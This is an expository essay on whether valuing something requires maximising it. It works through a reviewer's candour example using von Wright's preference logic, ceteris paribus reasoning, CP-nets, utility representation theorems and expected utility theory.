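# Does valuing something mean maximising it, or wanting more of it only in some contexts?

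## The question and the terms it needs

Valuing is the attitude people have towards the things that matter to them, such as honesty, health or freedom. Philosophers study what this attitude consists of, and decision theorists and economists study the preferences and choices that go with it. Someone who values a thing clearly wants some of it. The question, which falls between these fields, is whether she must want as much of it as she can get, or whether she can want a lot of it in one situation and only a little in another and still fully value it.

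Suppose a reviewer sincerely says, "I value candour". A colleague has written a paper with a serious flaw in its method, and she has to comment on it twice, first privately in his office and then in a public meeting in front of the people who decide on his funding. Her candour each time can be rated from 0 to 10, and she can be anywhere on this scale without lying. At 0 she keeps her whole opinion to herself, and at 10 she gives all of it without softening. In between, she might mention the flaw without saying how much damage it does, or raise it as a question.

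"I value candour" does not settle how candid she wants to be on each occasion. Reviewers with quite different preferences could say it and mean it. One would like to be as candid as possible both times. Another is blunt in the office and restrained in the meeting, because she thinks the blunt version would be a worse remark in the meeting, whether or not she could get away with it. A third does the opposite, because she believes that private talks are for encouragement and that the public is owed the full assessment.

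### What "maximise" can mean

It is natural to say of the reviewer who always wants more candour that she maximises it. But people use that word for at least three different claims, which are easier to keep apart with names:

- *More is better*: of two remarks that differ only in candour, the more candid one is always better.
- *Choose the most*: one should make the most candid remark available.
- *Choose the best*: one should make whichever remark is best overall, counting everything that matters.

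The reviewer can accept *more is better* and reject *choose the most*. Suppose she thinks that every extra degree of candour improves a remark, in the meeting as much as in the office, but she also cares whether her colleague keeps his funding. If the bluntest remark would lose him the grant, she softens it. Her view of candour hasn't changed, but she thinks his funding is worth giving up some candour for.

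She can also accept *choose the most* and reject *choose the best*. Suppose her institute's code obliges reviewers to give their full opinion, and she thinks it binds her even when she believes a gentler remark would leave everybody better off. She then believes that she should make the most candid remark although a different one would be best. Opponents of consequentialism could agree with her, but consequentialists could not, because consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) defines it, is the view that one ought to do whatever it would be best to do. However, if "best overall" already takes her duty to the code into account, the most candid remark may be the best one, and the two rules then lead to the same choice.

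Finally, she can accept *choose the best* and reject *more is better*. She always makes the remark she ranks highest. In the meeting, that is a moderately candid remark, because she thinks that in front of an audience, more candour makes a remark worse past a certain point.

Readers who have heard that economists assume people "maximise utility" can easily miss this last combination. The philosopher Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, warns that the phrase makes utility sound like a special good that people pursue and accumulate. He argues that it means only that people choose the option they rank highest among those they believe are available. The basic axioms don't restrict how people rank the options, so even a person who consistently sought pain for herself could satisfy them. The standard theory of rational choice therefore doesn't include the assumption that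 people prefer more commodities to fewer, and economists who want it have to add a separate axiom about the content of preferences.

### Levels, contexts and preferences

The word "value" is ambiguous. In *Values in science*, Elliott and Korf (2024) distinguish four concepts of value in the philosophy of science alone. The useful sense for the reviewer's case is the simple one, in which a value is something that somebody values, such as candour, health or freedom. The *level* of a value is how much of it is present, treated as a quantity, like a remark's position on the scale from 0 to 10. The *context* is everything else about the situation that the preferred level may depend on, such as who is in the room.

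The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference therefore compares two items, whereas notions like "good" or "is desired" apply to one item at a time. "I value candour" also mentions only one item. To turn it into a preference, somebody has to specify a second item and much of the context.

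In Hausman's example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his good suit. Hausman concludes that Jack has no preference between one scoop and two as such, at least none that would satisfy the economists' axioms. Jack can instead rank complete states of the world, two of which may differ only in the number of scoops. Hausman grants that this is an idealisation, since nobody has a full ranking of anything so detailed. Similarly, the reviewer may have no preference between a blunt remark and a mild one as such, but a firm preference between them when the remark is made in the office.

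The context can include the other options available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a polite dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes the same apple when the basket also contains an orange. Similarly, the reviewer might say less in the meeting if she can send her colleague a long written critique afterwards, and more if the meeting is her only chance.

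These terms let us describe two shapes of preference exactly. The notation (*x*, *c*) means having level *x* of the value in context *c*, with everything else held equal.

A preference is *monotone* in context *c* if, whenever *x* is higher than *y*, the person prefers (*x*, *c*) to (*y*, *c*).

A preference is *peaked* in context *c* if there is a best level, below the top of the scale, and she prefers higher levels to lower ones up to that point and lower levels to higher ones beyond it. The best level may differ between contexts. The definition does not determine whether a remark that falls a little short of the peak is better or worse than one that overshoots it, and two people with the same peak can disagree about this.

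Preferences can also have other shapes, such as one that rises and then goes flat, so that beyond some level the person does not care whether they have more.

### What valuing adds to preferring

Valuing is a standing attitude, whereas a preference can be momentary. Most recent writers think that valuing involves feelings and habits of thought as well as choices. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describes a woman, Peta, who judges ice cream sandwiches to be good and wants to eat one now because her friends have bet that she will. Without the bet she would rarely bother. Zhang calls this "one-off valuing" and suspects that it only resembles real valuing. Another customer, Peter, does have a standing attitude. He comes to the shop every Sunday because he finds the sandwiches delicious, and he would be upset to have to give them up. Judging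 a thing good is not enough for valuing it. Zhang also imagines a music lover who recognises the merits of death metal but has decided, after sitting through several concerts, that it is not for her.

Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, distinguish two accounts of what this standing attitude is. On what they call the surface-account, to value something is just to have the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree: to act in certain ways, feel certain things, and give certain considerations weight when deciding. On the layer-account, to value something is to have an underlying mental state that represents it as valuable, and that state normally causes the dispositions.

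Jahn and Beck illustrate the difference between the two accounts with the story of Barak, who once cared for his partner Abby in all the usual ways but has become severely depressed. He no longer tries to resolve tensions, hardly responds to her good and bad news, and forgets her needs. Yet he sincerely says he values the partnership. The surface-account implies that he has stopped valuing it, but a defender of the layer-account can take his statement as sufficient evidence that the underlying state is still there. Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts. They suspect that the choice depends partly on what one wants the concept of valuing for, such as deeper explanations of behaviour or honest self-examination.

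Neither account specifies how much of a thing a valuer wants. The layer-account requires a state that represents candour as valuable, which could mean valuable without limit or valuable only in some contexts. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's list of the elements of valuing, which Jahn and Beck discuss at length, has the same gap. For Scheffler, someone who values candour would at least believe that it is good, be susceptible to various emotions about it depending on the context, be disposed to regard those emotions as merited, and be disposed to treat considerations about candour as reasons for action in the relevant contexts. The reviewer could meet all these conditions with either a monotone preference or a peaked one.

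The surface-account raises this issue more directly because a disposition, as Jahn and Beck use the term, means that if a certain condition holds, the person will, or probably will, respond in a certain way. The answer then depends on how the condition is specified. The relevant disposition could be to be candid, or to be candid when there is no audience. Jahn and Beck face a version of this problem with Barak, since a critic could say that the relevant disposition was only ever to attend to Abby's needs while not depressed. They reply that even people who accept the surface-account disagree about which dispositions are characteristic of valuing a given thing. An example is the disagreement over whether restraint in the meeting shows a lack of commitment to candour or a proper grasp of it.

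Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, takes valuing to be an attitude that grounds dispositions "stable, across time and circumstances". Such stability is compatible with wanting more of something only in some contexts. If a reviewer is blunt in every office and guarded in every meeting, year after year, her disposition is stable and only her level of bluntness varies.

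### The two readings

The *maximising reading* is the view that valuing a thing means preferring more of it at every level and in every context, other things equal. The *contextual reading* is the view that valuing a thing means preferring more of it only in certain contexts or up to a certain level.

The maximising reading requires a monotone preference in every context. The contextual reading allows preferences that peak or go flat, and contexts in which the person wants none of the thing. The two readings conflict about any one person and any one value, because either she stops preferring more at some point or she doesn't. But both could be false as general claims about valuing. For example, the reviewer might value both knowledge and candour, but want ever more knowledge and only a limited amount of candour.

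The maximising reading has precedent in the theory of value, where philosophers have long made claims such as "pleasure is good" and "knowledge is good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value theory compares these with claims about good dancers. If Sue and Huw are both good dancers, one can ask straight away which is the better dancer. But if pleasure and knowledge are both good, asking which is better hardly makes sense until somebody specifies how much of each. Two rival explanations both make "more" part of the meaning. On the first, "pleasure is good" means roughly that, other things equal, it is better for there to be more pleasure. The second starts from values and holds that things are better just in case there is more of whatever is a value.

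This gives the maximising reading some support, though less than it may appear. These theories are about what it is for pleasure to be good, but the reviewer's sentence was about what she values, so applying them to it takes a further step. Sceptics also hold that "pleasure is good" is merely what remains when a speaker drops Jill and the experiencing from a sentence like "pleasure is good for Jill to experience". If they are right, the short sentence makes no special claim about amounts. Ordinary talk about goodness also includes many remarks about excess, such as that too much cholesterol is bad for your health.

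### What would count as evidence

The reviewer's statement that she values candour doesn't show which reading is true of her, since she would say it in either case. More specific statements are better evidence. "Nobody can be too candid" supports the maximising reading. "There is a time and a place" is weaker evidence for the contextual one, because people also say it when they only mean that candour has drawbacks. How far to trust such statements depends on the account of valuing. A layer-theorist can treat a sincere assertion as strong evidence of what is underneath. On the surface-account, the reviewer may be wrong about herself and would have to look at how she acts and feels before she could be sure.

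Her choices are hard to interpret. Suppose she makes the milder remark in the meeting. Hausman insists that choices show preferences only in combination with beliefs, and she may have believed, wrongly, that the chair had ruled out criticism of individual papers. Even if we knew her beliefs, we would also need to know what else she cares about. Hausman calls the preferences that explain choices *total*, because they take in everything the person regards as relevant. A *partial* preference ranks options in only one respect, as when a client ranks building designs by cost and then by appearance. A total preference for the mild remark is compatible with the maximising reading, because her concern for her colleague may have outweighed her concern for candour.

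On the maximising reading, the reviewer must see the extra candour as counting in favour of the blunt remark, even in the meeting. Saying that the remark is still better "as far as candour goes" does not show this if it only means that the remark contains more candour, because even people who do not value candour at all can agree with that.

Her deliberation and her feelings bear on this more directly. On the maximising reading, when she prepares for the meeting, the thought "that would be more candid" should still count for her as a reason to give the blunt version, even though other reasons outweigh it. On the contextual reading, the thought may carry no weight there, or may even count against the blunt version. Afterwards, she may feel that she held back something that deserved saying. If she thinks the feeling is merited, she is treating the missing candour as a loss, which fits the maximising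 reading. If she has no such feeling, or puts it down to habit, the contextual reading fits better. This evidence is suggestive at most, since people can regret things for confused reasons.

The strongest evidence of how a reviewer values candour would be her choice between two options that differ in candour and in nothing else she cares about. If she had a settled preference for the less candid option in even one such case, the maximising reading would be false of her. Preferring the more candid option every time would not quite prove that reading true, since there might always be a level or a context that nobody has tried. Such pairs are hard to find. In a public meeting, a blunter remark is nearly always more embarrassing for the colleague too, so a reviewer who prefers the milder version may be responding only to the embarrassment.

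## What it means to prefer more of something, other things equal

Most everyday preferences come with an unspoken "other things equal". In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table is better than a square one that is much the same in other ways, such as wood, height and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Similarly, someone who says "I prefer more candour" is comparing remarks that differ in candour but match in other respects, and what the preference implies depends on which respects have to match.

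### Von Wright's holistic preferences

The logician Sören Halldén published a logic of "better" in 1957, and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published *The Logic of Preference* in 1963. Von Wright studied preferences between states of affairs, such as a remark's being blunt and its being mild. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), he understood these preferences in terms of change. Suppose the reviewer prefers a blunt remark to a mild one. She would rather keep a blunt draft than exchange it for a mild one, and would rather exchange a mild draft for a blunt one than keep it. If she has no draft yet, she would rather end up with a blunt one.

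Von Wright's logic has five principles. A preference cannot run in both directions, and it carries over along a chain, so that someone who prefers blunt to moderate and moderate to mild also prefers blunt to mild. Preferring *p* to *q* means preferring *p* without *q* to *q* without *p*. Someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to each of them. The remaining principle, amplification, matters most here. If *r* is anything that *p* and *q* do not mention, then a person prefers *p* to *q* if and only if

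- she prefers (*p* and *r*) to (*q* and *r*), and
- she prefers (*p* and not *r*) to (*q* and not *r*).

*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella, other things equal. She must prefer the raincoat if she has her boots in both cases, and also if she has them in neither. She can still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without them, because then the boots differ too.

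If the reviewer prefers blunt remarks to mild ones in von Wright's sense, she must prefer them whether or not there is an audience. The same goes for any other circumstance her statement leaves out, so she must prefer bluntness in every context. Understood this way, an unqualified "I prefer more candour" commits her to the maximising reading. A reviewer who is blunt in the office but wants to be restrained in the meeting could not truthfully say it. She could still truthfully say "I value candour", unless valuing candour is the same as having this unqualified preference, which is the point in dispute.

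Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, calls preferences of this kind *holistic*. A person holistically prefers one state to another if, given any two possible worlds that differ only in which of those states they contain, she prefers the world with the first. He points out that holistic preferences do not rank all states from best to worst, even when the person can rank every pair of worlds, and he blames much earlier confusion on logicians' failure to notice this. The restrained reviewer, for example, has no holistic preference between blunt and mild, however firm her preference is in each setting.

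### Which outcomes to compare

Computer scientists had the same problem representing the goals of planning programs. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) begin with a simpler proposal, that desiring a feature means ranking every outcome that has it at least as high as every outcome that lacks it. This fails when someone has two desires. Suppose the reviewer desires both bluntness and privacy. Her desire for bluntness would make a blunt public remark at least as good as a mild private one, and her desire for privacy would make the mild private remark at least as good as the blunt public one, so she would have to be indifferent between them.

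Doyle and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of independent desires. The simple proposal sorts outcomes into just three grades, depending on whether all, only some or none of the desires come true, and all outcomes in the middle grade tie. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives the example of someone who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long ones. Under the proposal, she would have to regard a well-paid job with long hours as exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours.

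The definition that Doyle and colleagues adopt instead only compares outcomes that match. It treats an outcome as a complete list of which basic statements are true, and one can apply it in three steps:

1. Find the basic statements on which the presence of the feature depends.
2. Form every pair of outcomes in which one has the feature, the other lacks it, and the two agree on all other basic statements.
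3. Check whether the person ranks the outcome with the feature at least as high in every pair. If she does, she desires the feature. If she also ranks it strictly higher in at least one pair, she strictly desires it.

Doyle and colleagues' rule differs slightly from von Wright's, which holds constant whatever the statement does not mention. The description "candid, whether or not it rains" mentions the weather, so von Wright's rule would let the weather differ between the two outcomes being compared. But the weather doesn't affect whether a remark fits that description, so Doyle and colleagues would require the weather to be the same in both.

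Their strict desire is also weaker than the maximising reading. A reviewer who prefers bluntness in the office and is indifferent everywhere else would strictly desire it, because strict desire requires only one pair of remarks in which she strictly prefers the blunter one. The maximising reading requires her to prefer the blunter remark every time. If she prefers the milder remark in even one context, she meets neither definition.

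Features in this logic are either present or absent, whereas the reviewer's candour has eleven levels. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, show how to represent such levels. Each level gets its own statement ("candour is 0", "candour is 1" and so on), and exactly one of these statements must be true. "I prefer more candour" then becomes ten preferences, each for one level over the level just below it, with everything else held constant. If all the levels are possible, the other 45 comparisons follow from the chain principle.

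### All else equal and all else normal

People also use "other things equal" more loosely, to mean "in normal circumstances". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers red wine to white unless she is having fish. If fish is unusual for her, they would count "I prefer red, all else normal" as true, because it covers only her normal meals. But "I prefer red, all else equal" is false, because when she is having fish and only the wine changes, she prefers white.

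"I prefer more candour" can likewise be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose the reviewer does nearly all her reviewing in private, where she is as blunt as she can be, but prefers mild remarks on the rare occasions when there is an audience. Her statement is true with all else normal, because she normally reviews in private, but false with all else equal, because she prefers less candour when comparing two reviews that both have an audience.

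Adding a detail to the context shows which reading a person intends. If she means "I prefer more candour" in the "equal" sense, then she also prefers more candour in meetings, and in meetings on Tuesdays, because a preference that holds in all contexts holds in each of them. In the "normal" sense, this is only a reasonable guess, which she can correct by saying that meetings are an exception. Roughly speaking, Van Benthem and colleagues connect the two readings by treating an all-else-equal preference as a conjunction of a preference in normal conditions and the same preference in abnormal ones.

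An all-else-normal preference is therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute about valuing. It doesn't specify what the reviewer wants in abnormal cases, where she may want less candour or just as much as usual. Whoever applies the logic also has to decide which cases are normal. If the reviewer could declare a meeting abnormal after every mild remark, no remark would count against her claim. For the claim to be informative, she would have to list the exceptions in advance and state what she prefers in them.

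### Conditional preference networks

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, designed a notation for doing this in software such as recommender systems, whose users cannot be expected to rank thousands of outcomes one by one. A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, consists of variables, arrows between them, and a table for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the person's preference about the second may depend on the value of the first, called its *parent*. Each table gives the person's ranking of that variable's values for each combination of its parents' values, with everything else held constant.

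For the reviewer, two variables are enough. The setting can be private or public, and her candour can be high or low. Her preference about candour depends on the setting, so the setting is the parent of candour. Suppose that she also prefers private to public, whether the remark is candid or not. With ≻ for "is better, in her view, than", her tables are:

| Variable | Parent's value | Preference |
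|---|---|---|
| Setting | (no parent) | private ≻ public |
| Candour | private | high ≻ low |
| Candour | public | low ≻ high |

To get from these tables to a ranking of outcomes, one changes a single variable at a time:

1. In private, she prefers high candour to low, so private-high ≻ private-low.
2. With candour held at low, she prefers private to public, so private-low ≻ public-low.
3. In public, she prefers low candour to high, so public-low ≻ public-high.

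Putting these together yields

private-high ≻ private-low ≻ public-low ≻ public-high.

Boutilier and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup and wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. Boutilier and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that so little information is enough to rank all four dinners. Larger networks of such preferences can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

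The ranking puts every private remark above every public one. Private-low ranks above public-low even though private-low has the wrong amount of candour for its setting and public-low has the right amount. In a CP-net, preferences about a parent always take priority over preferences about its children in this way. Here, the result comes from step 2, where the reviewer prefers private to public even for a mild remark.

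Not every reviewer would accept step 2. One might think that a mild remark wastes an opportunity in private but is at least considerate in public. She prefers private when she is candid and public when she is mild, so each variable is now a parent of the other and the arrows form a loop. Her preferences are still consistent, because private-high and public-low each beat both private-low and public-high. Her tables don't determine which of the two better outcomes is best or which of the two worse ones is worst.

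Other loops are inconsistent. Suppose a reviewer has the same candour table but prefers private for mild remarks and public for candid ones. The reviewer then prefers private-high to private-low, private-low to public-low, public-low to public-high, and public-high to private-high, so no ranking can fit all four preferences. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network without loops always has at least one ranking that fits all its tables. You can construct one by taking a variable that has no parents, grouping the outcomes by its value from best to worst, and repeating the procedure with the remaining variables inside each group. Wanting more candour in one setting and less in another is therefore not in itself inconsistent.

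However, the reviewer can't combine her candour table with complete indifference to the setting. If she were indifferent to the setting at both levels of candour, she would prefer private-high to private-low, rank private-low equal to public-low, prefer public-low to public-high, and rank public-high equal to private-high. She would then prefer private-high to itself. So anyone whose preference about candour reverses with the setting must also care about the setting itself, for at least one level of candour. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a person who claims to be indifferent here probably just wants the two variables to match. A loop, or a single variable combining the two, would describe her better.

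A person choosing with a CP-net goes through the variables from parents to children and gives each the best value its table allows, skipping any that the situation has already fixed. The reviewer would choose a private meeting and be candid in it if she could choose everything, but if the meeting has to be public, she looks up the public row and chooses low candour.

### The two readings as tables

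The maximising reading can now be put exactly. For every context *c* and any two levels *x* and *y*, if *x* is higher than *y*, then (*x*, *c*) ≻ (*y*, *c*). In a CP-net, candour has no parents, and its table has a single row:

10 ≻ 9 ≻ 8 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0.

On the contextual reading, candour can have a parent, meaning a variable whose value can reverse the reviewer's preference between levels of candour. For some higher level *x* and lower level *y*, the reviewer prefers *x* in private, (*x*, private) ≻ (*y*, private), but *y* in public, (*y*, public) ≻ (*x*, public).

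A variable can have no parents and still not fit the maximising reading. A reviewer might think that 6 is the best level of candour in every setting, so that the single row of her preference table begins 6 ≻ 7 ≻ 5. Her preference about candour doesn't depend on context, and decision theorists would call it *preferentially independent* of the other variables. But it peaks at 6, and she rejects the maximising reading only because she thinks higher levels are worse.

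Doyle and Wellman prove a related result about people who can rank every pair of outcomes. If such a person does not always regard more of something as at least as good as less, there is some restricted context in which she strictly prefers less. There must be two outcomes that differ only in the amount of that thing, where the one with more is not at least as good. Since she can rank every pair, she must prefer the one with less, and that pair can serve as the context. So someone who rejects the maximising reading must either admit that she sometimes wants less or hold that at some point she becomes indifferent.

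The theorem is easy to satisfy, because the context may be as narrow as one pair of remarks on one afternoon. A CP-net requires more, since the reviewer has to name the feature that makes the difference. If ten yes-or-no features describe a remark and its circumstances, including whether it is candid, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. But if the setting is the only parent of candour, the candour table has two rows. By leaving out the other features, such as her colleague's seniority and the size of his grant, she claims that none of them ever reverses her preference. If she turned out to prefer being mild with senior colleagues even in private, her table would be wrong, whether she had filled it in herself or a program had learned it from her choices. A contextual preference with named parents can therefore be tested, just like a monotone one.

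### When the level cannot change alone

Both readings compare outcomes that differ only in candour. One could object that such outcomes often don't exist, which would make "other things equal" an empty phrase. Suppose that every blunt remark in the meeting humiliates the colleague and every mild one spares him. Then we can't compare a blunt remark with a mild one while keeping his humiliation constant.

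In Doyle and Wellman's logic, a claim about every matching pair is trivially true if there are no pairs. The reviewer would then rank blunt remarks in the meeting at least as high as mild ones, and mild ones at least as high as blunt ones, so she would have no strict preference. The objection is as much of a problem for the contextual reading as for the maximising one, because "in public, I prefer less candour" also needs matching pairs.

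A group of five people illustrates the problem: one is tall and thin, one tall and trim, one medium and thin, one medium and trim, and one short and fat. Someone ranks taller people above shorter ones and thinner people above fatter ones, other things equal. These preferences don't imply that the short, fat person comes last, though one would expect them to. Nobody else in the group is short or fat, so nobody differs from that person in height alone or in weight alone.

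Doyle and Wellman's remedy is to add more individuals, "real or fictitious". An imaginary short, trim person makes the ranking possible, because the tall, trim person ranks above the short, trim one, who ranks above the short, fat one. The reviewer could also imagine a colleague whom nothing embarrasses, or an audience that has already heard the criticism from someone else, and ask herself whether she would still prefer the milder remark. Many people could answer this. But Doyle and Wellman also say that one should not demand comparisons between outcomes that the person knows to be impossible, and some outcomes are impossible even in imagination. The reviewer cannot reveal a flaw to an audience that remains ignorant of it. If she has to hold the audience's knowledge constant, imagining other people does not help, and the objection succeeds.

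Another remedy is to hold fewer things constant. In van Benthem and colleagues' logic, each statement of preference comes with an explicit list of what must stay the same. The reviewer could list the setting, the topic and her colleague's funding, and leave out his embarrassment. She then has plenty of pairs to compare, but her preference is now about candour together with the embarrassment it causes. Hansson, as Bienvenu and colleagues describe his approach, compares the blunt and mild outcomes that are as similar as possible. This also gives her outcomes to compare, but it has the same drawback, since even the most similar pair of remarks in the meeting will differ in how much they humiliate the colleague.

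Any list of the things to be held equal is also unlikely to be complete. Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, point out that someone who prefers white wine to red may still prefer red wine on a sunny deck with a book to white wine during a beating with an iron bar. Nobody who states a preference about wine thinks to list such conditions. Seligman and Girard therefore propose a more flexible logic, in which two situations must agree on everything listed to count as equal, but may agree on the whole list and still not count as equal.

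The objection does show that "other things equal" can mean different things to different speakers. Two reviewers may both say they prefer more candour, other things equal, but disagree about the meeting only because one holds the colleague's embarrassment constant and the other lets it rise with the candour. They would have to compare their lists of what they hold constant before they could tell whether they value candour differently. Even then, they could not tell from their tables whether an audience changes the value of candour itself or only its effects.

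## Maximising utility does not require maximising any one value

Decision theory seems to supply a quick argument for the maximising reading, and the argument would cover every value at once:

1. A rational person's preferences satisfy certain axioms.
2. If a person's preferences satisfy those axioms, there is a utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes) that represents her as maximising utility.
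3. Therefore, a rational person maximises what she values.

If this argument worked, a reviewer who is blunt in the office and restrained in the meeting would have to be irrational, or else not really value candour. Philosophers disagree about premise 1, and premise 2 is a mathematical theorem, but the conclusion doesn't follow even if both are true.

### From a ranking to a utility function

The two basic axioms are completeness and transitivity. A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, she ranks the first at least as high as the second or the second at least as high as the first. They are *transitive* if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. A utility function represents her preferences if it gives one outcome at least as high a number as another exactly when she ranks it at least as high.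 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the basic theorem that, if there are finitely many outcomes, some utility function represents a person's preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive.

One such function gives each outcome a number equal to how many outcomes she ranks no higher than it, including itself. If she prefers A to B, then by transitivity every outcome counted for B is also counted for A. A itself is counted for A but not for B, so A's number is higher. Outcomes that she ranks equally get the same number.

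The reviewer's conditional preference network ranked four outcomes, from a candid remark in private (the best) to a candid remark in public (the worst). Counting gives these utilities:

| Setting | Low candour | High candour |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 3 | 4 |
| Public | 2 | 1 |

If the reviewer always picks the available outcome with the highest number, she maximises utility, even though more candour raises her utility in private and lowers it in public. Across all eleven levels of candour, her utility could keep rising in one setting, peak at level 4 in another and stay flat in a third. The theorem would still apply, because the counting method uses only each outcome's position in her ranking, not what the outcome contains.

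The conclusion follows only if we also assume that utility always rises with the level of anything a person values. But that assumption is the maximising reading itself, so anyone who doubts that reading will reject the assumption too.

A defender of the argument could reply that the reviewer wants to maximise candour that suits the setting. But in the table, a mild remark in private, which suits its setting badly, gets a higher number than a mild remark in public, which suits its setting well. The defender would have to adjust the supposed value until it matched her utility exactly. It would then be utility under another name, and everyone with a utility function would "maximise" it, including people who do not care about candour. The reviewer also said that she values candour, which is different from suitability.

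Only the order of the utilities matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 400 would represent the reviewer's ranking as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The numbers also don't show how she makes up her mind. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, complain that economists often model people "as if" they maximised utility even when they clearly decide in some quite different way. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and argue that theorems of this kind can neither explain what utilities are nor justify the rule that people should maximise them.

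Someone can also maximise a value without having a utility function. Suppose that candour and brevity both vary continuously, and that a reviewer always prefers the more candid of two remarks, however long-winded, and considers brevity only to break ties. She maximises candour, and her preferences are complete and transitive. But a utility function would have to give each level of candour its own interval of numbers, so that briefer remarks at that level could get higher numbers. There are uncountably many levels, and the number line contains only countably many non-overlapping intervals, so no utility function can represent her preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu used a preference of this type in 1954 to show that complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee a utility function when there are infinitely many outcomes.

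### Doubts about the axioms

Completeness is the more doubtful of the two axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some economists define preference as choice, which makes completeness automatic, because a person facing two options has to do something. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that explains choices, and people often have not made that judgement. Many theorists therefore require only that a person could fill in the gaps in her ranking without violating transitivity.

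Choosing the best option doesn't require a complete ranking either. Price, writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argued that to pick the best of several phones you have to place them all on one scale of preference. A reader replied that the buyer only has to prefer phone A to each of the others. She could do that even if she preferred B to C, C to D and D to B, and no single scale could fit those preferences.

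The economist Amartya Sen developed a theory of choice for people who cannot rank all their options. On the definition Gray gives in *Optimization and Maximization*, an option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) distinguishes optimising from maximising, which requires only choosing an option that no other option beats. The two are equivalent when preferences are complete. Suppose, however, that the reviewer can either talk to her colleague in his office or write him a long critique, and cannot rank one against the other. Neither option is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. But since neither beats the other, both are maximal, and she maximises whichever she chooses.

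Sen cares about this because people may have to choose before they have finished judging, as when a reviewer hasn't made up her mind by the time the meeting starts. Maximising in his sense is even further from the view that valuing something means maximising it, because a person can do it without having a utility function at all, let alone one that rises with every value.

The philosopher Warren Quinn challenged transitivity by imagining a man who wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. The extra pain each time is negligible, so he prefers every setting to the one before. Yet by the end he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. A person can therefore want the next step every time without wanting the top of the scale. Likewise, the reviewer may prefer each additional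 degree of candour from 0 to 10, but it follows that she prefers 10 to 0 only if her preferences are transitive. Defenders of transitivity can say that the man is irrational, but they then need an argument that does not assume transitivity.

### What risk adds

So far, utilities show only the order of outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to make the distances between them meaningful as well, by having people rank lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem adds two axioms to completeness and transitivity:

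- *Continuity*: if a person ranks three outcomes as worst, middling and best, there is some lottery between the worst and the best that she finds exactly as good as the middling one.
- *Independence*: if she ranks A at least as high as B, she still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third outcome.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising *expected* utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Once we choose a zero and a unit, her preferences between lotteries determine all the other utilities.

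Suppose the reviewer's favourite level of candour in the meeting is 4 and her least favourite is 10, and we assign these levels utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a remark at level 7 and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of level 4 and a one-quarter chance of level 10, then level 7 has a utility of 0.75. The lottery measures how steeply her utility falls as candour rises from 4 to 10.

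The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who would say they'd never risk their lives for $10, and so seem to reject continuity, would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a tiny risk of death. A reviewer who considers brevity only to break ties would violate continuity, because she would refuse any gamble that carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of a less candid remark and otherwise made her remark briefer. The four axioms therefore exclude the most single-minded devotion to candour but permit the restrained reviewer's preferences.

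A person who always prefers more of something can maximise her expected utility without maximising the amount she expects to get. Suppose an employee always prefers more days of leave to fewer, and her utility for *x* extra days is √*x*. Her employer offers her a choice between 5 extra days for certain and a coin toss that gives her either 0 or 16.

| Option | Average number of days | Expected utility |
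|---|---|---|
| 5 days for certain | 5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Even chance of 0 or 16 days | ½ × 0 + ½ × 16 = 8 | ½ × √0 + ½ × √16 = 2 |

She takes the 5 days, although the coin toss would give her 3 more on average. Since √4 = 2, she would be indifferent between the coin toss and 4 days for certain. She would always choose the larger average only if each extra day added the same amount to her utility.

The sixteenth day may matter less to her than the first, or she may care about all sixteen equally and dislike gambling. Several critics, including the philosopher Lara Buchak, object that standard decision theory cannot distinguish these two attitudes because it represents both with the same curve. In a comment under Price's post, Gelman likewise calls it a mistake to equate risk aversion with a utility function for money that flattens out. The shape of a utility function is therefore uncertain evidence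 of how much a person values each additional unit.

### Dependence on the situation and on the menu

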